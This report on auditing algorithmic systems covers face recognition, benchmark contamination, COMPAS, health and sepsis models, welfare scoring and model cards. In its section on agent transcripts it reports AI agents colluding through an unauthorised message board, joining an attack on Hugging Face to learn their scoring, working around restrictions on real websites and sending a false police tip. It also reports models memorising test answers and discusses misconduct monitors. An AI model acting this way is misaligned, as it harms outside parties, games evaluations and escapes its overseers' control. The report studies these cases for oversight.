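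NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a separate test of searches in a database of about 350,000 people. In some of its examples, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Large gaps therefore still occurred, but a buyer could avoid them.

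These ratios depend partly on how many people from each group are in the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. NIST's database had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches occur within a group, correcting for group size would reduce the 200-fold difference to about 60-fold and increase the 19-fold difference to about 50-fold. NIST warns against applying its figures to other databases. The algorithms are prototypes, so Grother and colleagues advise anyone who runs a face recognition system to test it on their own images.

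### Narrow repairs and the cost of test faces

Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) soon published objections to the method they had used in Gender Shades and its re-test. *Saving Face* tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. In gender classification, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both named in earlier audits. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which no public audit had covered.

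The products also guessed people's ages, which the earlier audits had not tested. Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points and did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may repair only the tasks that auditors examine. The age result is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests, because the celebrities in the four groups differed in age. The lighter-skinned women averaged 32 and the darker-skinned women 37. Nobody had measured the gap in earlier versions either, so it may have been shrinking. NIST now tests age estimation too, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms submitted to the agency.

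A test can also distract from whether anyone should perform the task at all. Gender classification can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as the company intended, and an audit that rewards equal accuracy may make the practice look acceptable.

Collecting the faces intrudes on people's privacy, and it most affects the groups that the audit is meant to help. Black celebrities were scarce in the database that Raji and colleagues used, so balancing the sample made a photograph of a Black celebrity twice as likely to be included as one of a white celebrity. None of the celebrities had agreed to this, and the team had no practical way to ask them. IBM went further when it built a large, diverse collection of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

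Synthetic faces might reduce this cost. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) checked whether they ranked groups by false match rate in the same order as real faces. For one system, the correlation was 0.75 on edited images and 0.57 on CCTV stills, where 1 would mean the same order. The uncertainty range for the first figure was 0.36 to 0.93, so synthetic faces can point to a likely problem but can't yet replace real photographs. On the real faces, the system's false match rate was 8.7 times as high for the worst-affected group as for the least affected.

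Companies can also make a second audit harder. IBM removed face recognition from its public product in September 2019, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall. IBM's decision stopped new developers from using a flawed product, but business customers may have kept using software that outsiders could no longer test.

### When a model has already seen the test

Raji and colleagues expected their test to become useless, because its photographs were public and companies could train on them. Language models are especially exposed to this problem because their developers train them on huge amounts of text and code from the internet, which may include the test questions and answers.

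SWE-bench Verified is a shared test set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and must write a repair. Hidden tests then check whether the repair fixes the fault without breaking the rest of the program. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark to remove flawed ones. It became a standard measure of how well models write code.

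In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

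Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole set. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

OpenAI also checked for leaks by using GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes.

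This is convincing evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added to each model's score. The engineers also looked only at problems that a model had often failed, so they were unlikely to find tests that accepted bad repairs.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it soon had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

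If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model must therefore have passed about a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also have remembered or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

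### Private and refreshed tests

One remedy is to keep the questions private. OpenAI now favours tests such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Reviewers can accept a good answer that an automatic test would reject, but their grading is slow and expensive. Privacy is also harder to maintain than in NIST's tests, where developers hand over their software and the photographs stay with the agency. Most outside testers of a leading language model have to send their questions to the developer's computers. After the first test, they depend on the developer not to train on those questions.

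Another remedy is to replace the questions regularly with ones written after the model's training ended. The auditor can then compare its scores on the old and new questions. If the new questions are no harder, a much lower score on them suggests that the model had memorised answers to the old ones. However, scores from different years are no longer directly comparable.

Neither remedy fixes faulty grading, and new questions need as much checking as old ones. A model may also detect that it is being tested even when the questions are secret. Secrecy can make faults harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-Bench Pro, for example, only because many of its tasks were public. If a developer writes, keeps and grades a private test of its own model, nobody else can tell whether a high score reflects skill or lax grading. An independent body could instead hold the questions, let outside experts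 inspect them in confidence, and publish each batch after retiring it.

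## Checking a system against records of real decisions

Records of a system in use cover the people it scored and the threshold that staff applied, whereas matched inputs and shared test sets consist of cases that an auditor invented or selected. Some records also contain the outcome, such as whether a patient fell ill, which an auditor can compare with the prediction.

Records have weaknesses too. An auditor can't change one detail of a real person's case and keep the rest the same, so a gap between groups may come from other differences between their members. The system's decisions can also hide the outcome, as with rejected job applicants. A court that jails a defendant because of a high risk score never learns what that person would have done if released. And people usually keep records for another purpose, such as billing, so the outcome they record may not be the one that matters.

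### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to commit another crime. An interviewer asks the defendant up to 137 questions about topics such as housing, education and friends' arrests (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024, *Making Algorithms Public*). The program combines the answers with the defendant's criminal record, and judges see the resulting scores when they decide whether to release the defendant before trial.

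*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, checked these scores in 2016. They chose Broward County, Florida, because it used COMPAS for decisions about release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores, from 1 to 10, of everyone it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 people with a score from before trial. They then matched these people by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

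The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives their results for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
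| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

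Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, analyzed the same data and rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the last row of the table, where a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants, so a judge could read the score the same way for both. ProPublica had published those figures too, and the dispute was over which row measured fairness rather than over the arithmetic.

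### Why both sides' figures could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool generally can't meet both standards when the groups have different rates of re-arrest. The proof uses an equation that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest. PPV is the positive predictive value, also called precision. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

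The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the number of people with a new arrest for each person without one. The last, 1 − FNR, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged as risky. Multiplying the two gives the number of correct flags for each person without a new arrest. The middle factor is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, so the product of all three is the number of wrong flags for each person without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate.

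Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people have a new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them. These 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In the group with a base rate of 40%, the tool correctly flags 240 of the 400 people who have a new arrest and wrongly flags 160 others. Because 600 people in this group have no new arrest, the false positive rate is 160 out of 600, or about 27%.

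The tool could raise that 27% to 40% and keep its precision the same, but only by flagging 90% of the people with a new arrest in the group with the lower base rate. The false negative rate would then be 10% in that group and 40% in the other. The tool can have equal precision and equal error rates for both groups only if their base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly. The same equation applies to human judges.

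The theorem doesn't determine the size of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS's overall precision and false negative rate had applied to both groups, the difference in base rates would have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The observed rates, 45% and 23%, were further apart because, among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS also flagged a larger share of those who were Black. The defendants' records don't fully explain the gap either. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72.

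Precision and both error rates can't all be equal across the two groups. Chouldechova found that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and precision as white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. Letting precision differ a little between the groups would reduce accuracy much less. One way to do that is to set a different threshold for each race, but then two people with the same score could be treated differently.

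Which error matters most depends on what the court does with the score. If judges added a year to the sentence of everyone with a medium or high score, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.6 months longer than white defendants who would not have reoffended, because the gap in false positive rates is 21 percentage points. If a high score led to help with housing or addiction instead, a false positive would do less harm, and equal precision would be a more reasonable requirement. ProPublica measured the scores' errors but not how many people judges jailed because of them, so its figures can't show which error matters most in Broward County.

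### A mistake in the data, and a deeper problem

Researchers have needed real data to test hundreds of fairness methods, and ProPublica's became a standard choice because the newsroom published it. A serious mistake in the data went unreported for three years, until *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) described it. ProPublica had collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had received their score by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people with later scores if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This wrongly added 998 people and raised the two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

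The main finding still holds. ProPublica calculated the false positive rate only from people without a new arrest, and all 998 had one, so the mistake did not affect that rate. The false negative rate hardly changed either, because COMPAS had scored the extra people much like the others with a new arrest. But precision depends on the base rate, and by Chouldechova's equation it would fall from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together once the mistake is corrected, so the mistake had made COMPAS look more reliable than it was. Somebody outside the newsroom was able to find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data.

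Even in a corrected sample, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people without a new arrest may have committed a crime. If police catch Black offenders more often than white ones, then among defendants with the same COMPAS score, white defendants would offend more than Black defendants despite being arrested about as often. Nobody can test this with arrest records alone.

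The companies in the Gender Shades study accepted its results, but the COMPAS audit started a dispute that was never resolved. Geiger and colleagues consider the dispute useful because it drew the public into wider questions, including whether courts should judge people by comparing them with past defendants at all. That is a fair point about public debate, but a county deciding whether to keep using COMPAS still needs someone to choose a standard, because statistics can't determine which one to use.

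### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

An audit of medical software avoided the problem of a misleading outcome because its records contained a better measure. American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes of extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, the data used to calculate those scores, and the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

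The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The scoring algorithm did not use race as an input.

The cause was what the developers had trained the program to predict. They wanted to find patients with great medical needs, but the program's target was how much each patient would cost in the following year. It predicted cost equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty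 getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

An auditor who compared scores only with costs would have passed the program. COMPAS's defenders relied on this kind of check, which tests whether people with the same score have the same outcome regardless of race. Obermeyer and colleagues applied it to illness and found that patients of different races with the same score were not equally sick.

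To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded in the year the program was trying to predict. No real program would have that information in advance, so 46.5% is a rough upper limit on what a repair might achieve.

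In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained three new models the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and tested them on patients they had kept out of the training data.

| Target of the new model | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
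| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer to predict cost, although predicting avoidable cost would serve that aim better than predicting total cost and would select more Black patients.

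The hospital referred patients with scores above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them. This gave doctors a chance to correct for errors in the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those among them with the worst predicted health.

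The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is a strong result, but it comes from past data. Obermeyer and colleagues reported a plan to put an improved version into use, but no evidence of how it affected patients in practice.

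### A sepsis alarm and its developer's figures

Auditors can also use records to test a developer's claims about accuracy. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

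Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

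In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms and attributed the difference between Epic's results and the Michigan team's to how each defined sepsis and its onset. Epic relied on billing codes, whereas the Michigan team thought a clinical definition was more useful to hospitals and patients. Billing codes record what a hospital treated so that insurers can be billed, and they are a poor guide to when the illness started.

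A prediction is useful only if it gives doctors new information, so its timing matters. One of the original model's inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in two county emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and its median warning time was zero minutes.

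*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient a few weeks before. A sudden change in the kind of patients a hospital treats can make a model less accurate, and even accurate alerts are a burden when staff have no time to respond. Michigan's validation study could not have detected either effect because its data ended in October 2019.

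In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, precision roughly doubled, but it was still only 13% to 26%. Catching 60% required a threshold score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

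Even these results somewhat overstate the model's performance. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. That excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, including some patients who were already ill when they arrived. The measure also counts a hospital stay as a success if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold, even if it does so days too early to be useful. If each score has to predict sepsis within the next four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.86 for hospital stays but 0.62 for individual predictions, and about 24 false alerts for each true one.

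More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, according to Epic's own figures, despite the public criticism and the better version.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Auditors of hospital software usually work with whatever records a customer can supply. The city of Amsterdam went further by giving journalists several versions of its Smart Check model and data on how those versions had scored real applicants. The city had built Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review published the results in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

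Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. The first version was still more likely to flag innocent applicants if they were not Dutch. The developers changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap almost disappeared in their tests. In 2023 the city tried the revised model on new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city's caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

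Reweighting worked on the old records but failed on new applicants, probably in part because it corrects for patterns in past cases, and new applicants may differ. The training data also had the same limitation as the courts' records, since a city learns whether an application was wrong only if somebody investigates it. The model was therefore trained on applicants whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, but it was used to assess all applicants.

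A live trial was therefore necessary, and the city deserves credit for running one before adopting the system. The city's openness also let outsiders compare the versions, which they could not have done by testing only the last one. Other agencies may prefer to release records only after removing or altering personal details. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and health coverage, and found that such privacy measures could make even a simple comparison between groups unreliable.

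### Transcripts and logs of AI agents

Chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out tasks by browsing websites or running programs) leave a different kind of record. A transcript contains the instructions, the model's replies and often its written reasoning. A log lists actions such as opening a page or running a command. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats access to such logs as part of what makes a system auditable, and notes that the EU's AI Act includes record-keeping duties for high-risk systems.

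An AI agent's transcripts can show how something went wrong in more detail than a court's table of scores and arrests. But they don't list the outcome as the table does, so someone must read a transcript and decide whether the agent misbehaved. Harm outside the company's computers may not appear in the transcript at all.

Two investigations in 2026 relied on records of this kind. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them.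 A reviewer reading one agent's transcript at a time could easily have missed the scale of this cooperation.

The agents had been working for OpenAI, so OpenAI held the records that an investigator needed. METR could examine the agents' conduct in depth only after the break-in and with the company's cooperation. ProPublica, by contrast, got court and jail records without needing Northpointe's consent.

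Anthropic investigated its own models, which makes its review a first-party audit. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

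One of these actions took place in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was shorter than the three years between the release of Epic's sepsis model and the Michigan study, but an agent can send thousands of messages in two months. The police had only the tip, which their system had marked as spam, and could not have checked Anthropic's logs themselves.

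Companies have trouble finding such cases quickly because serious misconduct is rare and the logs are enormous. If it occurs in one session in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one example. Companies therefore use other models to pick out suspicious transcripts, but as with the sepsis alarm, false alarms can far outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. In 100,000 sessions with ten serious cases, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be below 1%.

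An auditor who receives only the transcripts that a company's monitor flagged can check whether those flags were justified, but can't estimate how much misconduct the monitor missed. That estimate also requires a random sample of unflagged transcripts, and even a large sample may contain no examples of the rarest kinds of misconduct.

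## Documentation: datasheets, model cards and system cards

A log or a court record shows what a system did, but an auditor also needs to know what the developer built it to do and how the developer tested it. The auditor can then check the system against its stated purpose and repeat the tests. The dispute over Amazon's face recognition was about the confidence threshold, and the one over Epic's model was about the definition of sepsis. A standard form with a line for each of these facts might not have prevented the disputes, but it would have put each company's claims on record before anyone tested them.

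In 2018 researchers proposed two such forms, the datasheet for datasets and the model card for trained models.

### Seven groups of questions about a dataset

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They argued that biased data can affect a machine learning system just as a faulty capacitor can upset a whole circuit. Their datasheet is a set of written answers to questions, grouped into seven stages of a dataset's life.

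| Part | What the dataset's creators explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made it, on whose behalf, and who paid |
| Composition | What each entry represents, what label it carries, which groups of people it identifies, and what is missing or wrong |
| Collection | How and when they gathered the data, what they paid the workers, and whether the people in the data knew and consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
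| Uses | What people have used it for, and what nobody should use it for |
| Distribution | Who can get it, and under what licence or legal restrictions |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, where they list the corrections, and what happens to old versions |

Some of these answers would have helped in earlier audits. The hospital risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined used each patient's cost in the following year as its label. A hospital that read this in a datasheet could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of illness. ProPublica made a mistake in its COMPAS data about which defendants it had followed for two years, and a written account of the collection period might have exposed the mistake sooner.

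Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. When product teams at two large American technology companies tried an early version, they tended to avoid the questions about law and ethics, which were in a separate section, so Gebru and colleagues spread these questions across the other sections. After comments from lawyers, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about facts. Factual questions also suit auditors, because a description of how people gave consent is easier to check than a company's opinion that it obeyed the law.

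A datasheet can't prove that a dataset contains what its creators claim, and Gebru and colleagues did not intend it to. Creators also can't foresee every use of the dataset. If they took their data from websites, they may be unable to identify the people in it or ask for their consent.

### The model card and its smile detector

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document for each trained model, divided into nine parts. Its main example is a card for a program that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling.

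The first part, model details, covers who built the model, when, which version it is and how it works. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto made version 1 of the smile detector in 2018 by further training a face-recognition neural network to recognise smiles. The second part, intended use, lists three uses, mainly for younger users: amusing photo apps, descriptions for blind people and searches for smiling photos. It rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged only how a face looked.

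The third part, factors, lists what might change how well the model works. For the smile detector, these factors include gender, age, race, skin type, the camera and lens, lighting and humidity. The developers tested only gender and age, because no public set of smiling faces had labels for the rest. The fourth part, metrics, explains which errors the developers measured and at what threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, they reported the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong).

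Two parts describe the evaluation data and the training data, which for this model were separate portions of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The seventh part, quantitative analyses, gives results for each group and for combinations of groups. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, and the false negative rate was higher for men overall than for women. The ethical considerations part states that the photographs are of public figures. The last part, caveats and recommendations, states that the tests did not cover race or skin type and treated gender as binary.

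The result for older men needs careful interpretation because the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus precision, depends on the base rate, as in the COMPAS dispute. If older men smile less often in CelebA, more of the "smiling" predictions about them will be wrong even if the detector has the same true and false positive rates for every group. An auditor can investigate this because the card includes the dataset and the threshold, but it sets no maximum acceptable error rate for any of the listed uses.

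A second example compares two versions of a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. The developers put identity words into template sentences, much as an outside auditor puts different names on a résumé. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5's performance varied less from word to word. A card for version 1 would have misled users of version 5, so each release needs its own card.

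Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits. IBM researchers proposed a related form, the FactSheet, modelled on suppliers' declarations of conformity. It describes a whole AI service and, according to Gebru and colleagues, records whether the service's datasets have datasheets.

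### What developers leave out

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and its card appears on the model's page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models there on 1 October 2022. Only 43% had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They then searched the 32,111 cards automatically for keywords that indicate the standard sections.

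| Section | Share of all cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Auditors most need the sections on limitations and evaluation, but most cards had neither. Liang and colleagues found sentences about results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, though a search for sentences may miss numbers in tables. The results usually covered a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that was central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal. Few cards had an environmental section, and model-building software had apparently generated about 85% of those sections.

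Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, then compared downloads with those of 92 similar models. Average weekly downloads rose by 2.2% for the first batch, against 2.4% for the comparison group. They rose by 29% for the second batch, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

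The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing because the comparison models were available during the same holiday, and the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second upload. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that good documentation attracts users. Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people were choosing more suitable models.

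Model cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found cards for 67% of them. The median card had about 238 words. When developers adapt an existing model, the new card tends to be shorter than the original and to contain more template text. Warnings about the original model can therefore disappear after a few rounds of adaptation, even if the adapted models still have its faults.

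Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety information, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses. The researchers searched for safety terms, and many of the safety sections they found were general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, with no description of any testing. Within this group, a model's popularity did not predict how much its documentation covered safety. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

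Even long cards omit much of what Mitchell and colleagues asked for. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 detailed cards for popular models, each with at least 1,000 words of description. Of these, 45 had no decision threshold and 44 had no results for combinations of groups. Some of the models generate text or images, so a threshold may not apply to them. But developers can still compare combinations of groups, for example by measuring whether a speech recognition model makes more mistakes with older women than with younger men.

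### Why documentation is incomplete

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their own software. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models. About two-thirds said time pressure often or always hindered documentation, about 40% said the same of the difficulty of recording every technical detail, and only about 13% said the same of the fear of helping competitors.

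These answers come from about 7% of the publishers the researchers invited, and most of those who replied release no more than five models a year. The answers are therefore weak evidence about the largest companies, where competition may matter more. Small publishers could still benefit from tools that record technical details during training, because lack of time is a bigger obstacle for many of them than unwillingness.

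Users and publishers also disagreed about where information belongs. For example, publishers mostly put test results in the README file, while users most often looked for them in the model card. On Hugging Face these are the same file, so some of this disagreement may only be about names. When users can't find what they need, they search other websites, run their own tests or choose another model, which a job applicant or patient affected by the model can't do.

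### From model card to system card

The nine parts of a model card fit a smile detector because it has one task and countable errors, but a chatbot has neither. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on components outside the model, such as the developer's added instructions, filters that block some requests, and tools for searching the web or running programs. A card for the model alone would leave these out.

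Developers of generative models therefore began to publish system cards, longer reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes system cards as a development of the model card and of similar documents for datasets.

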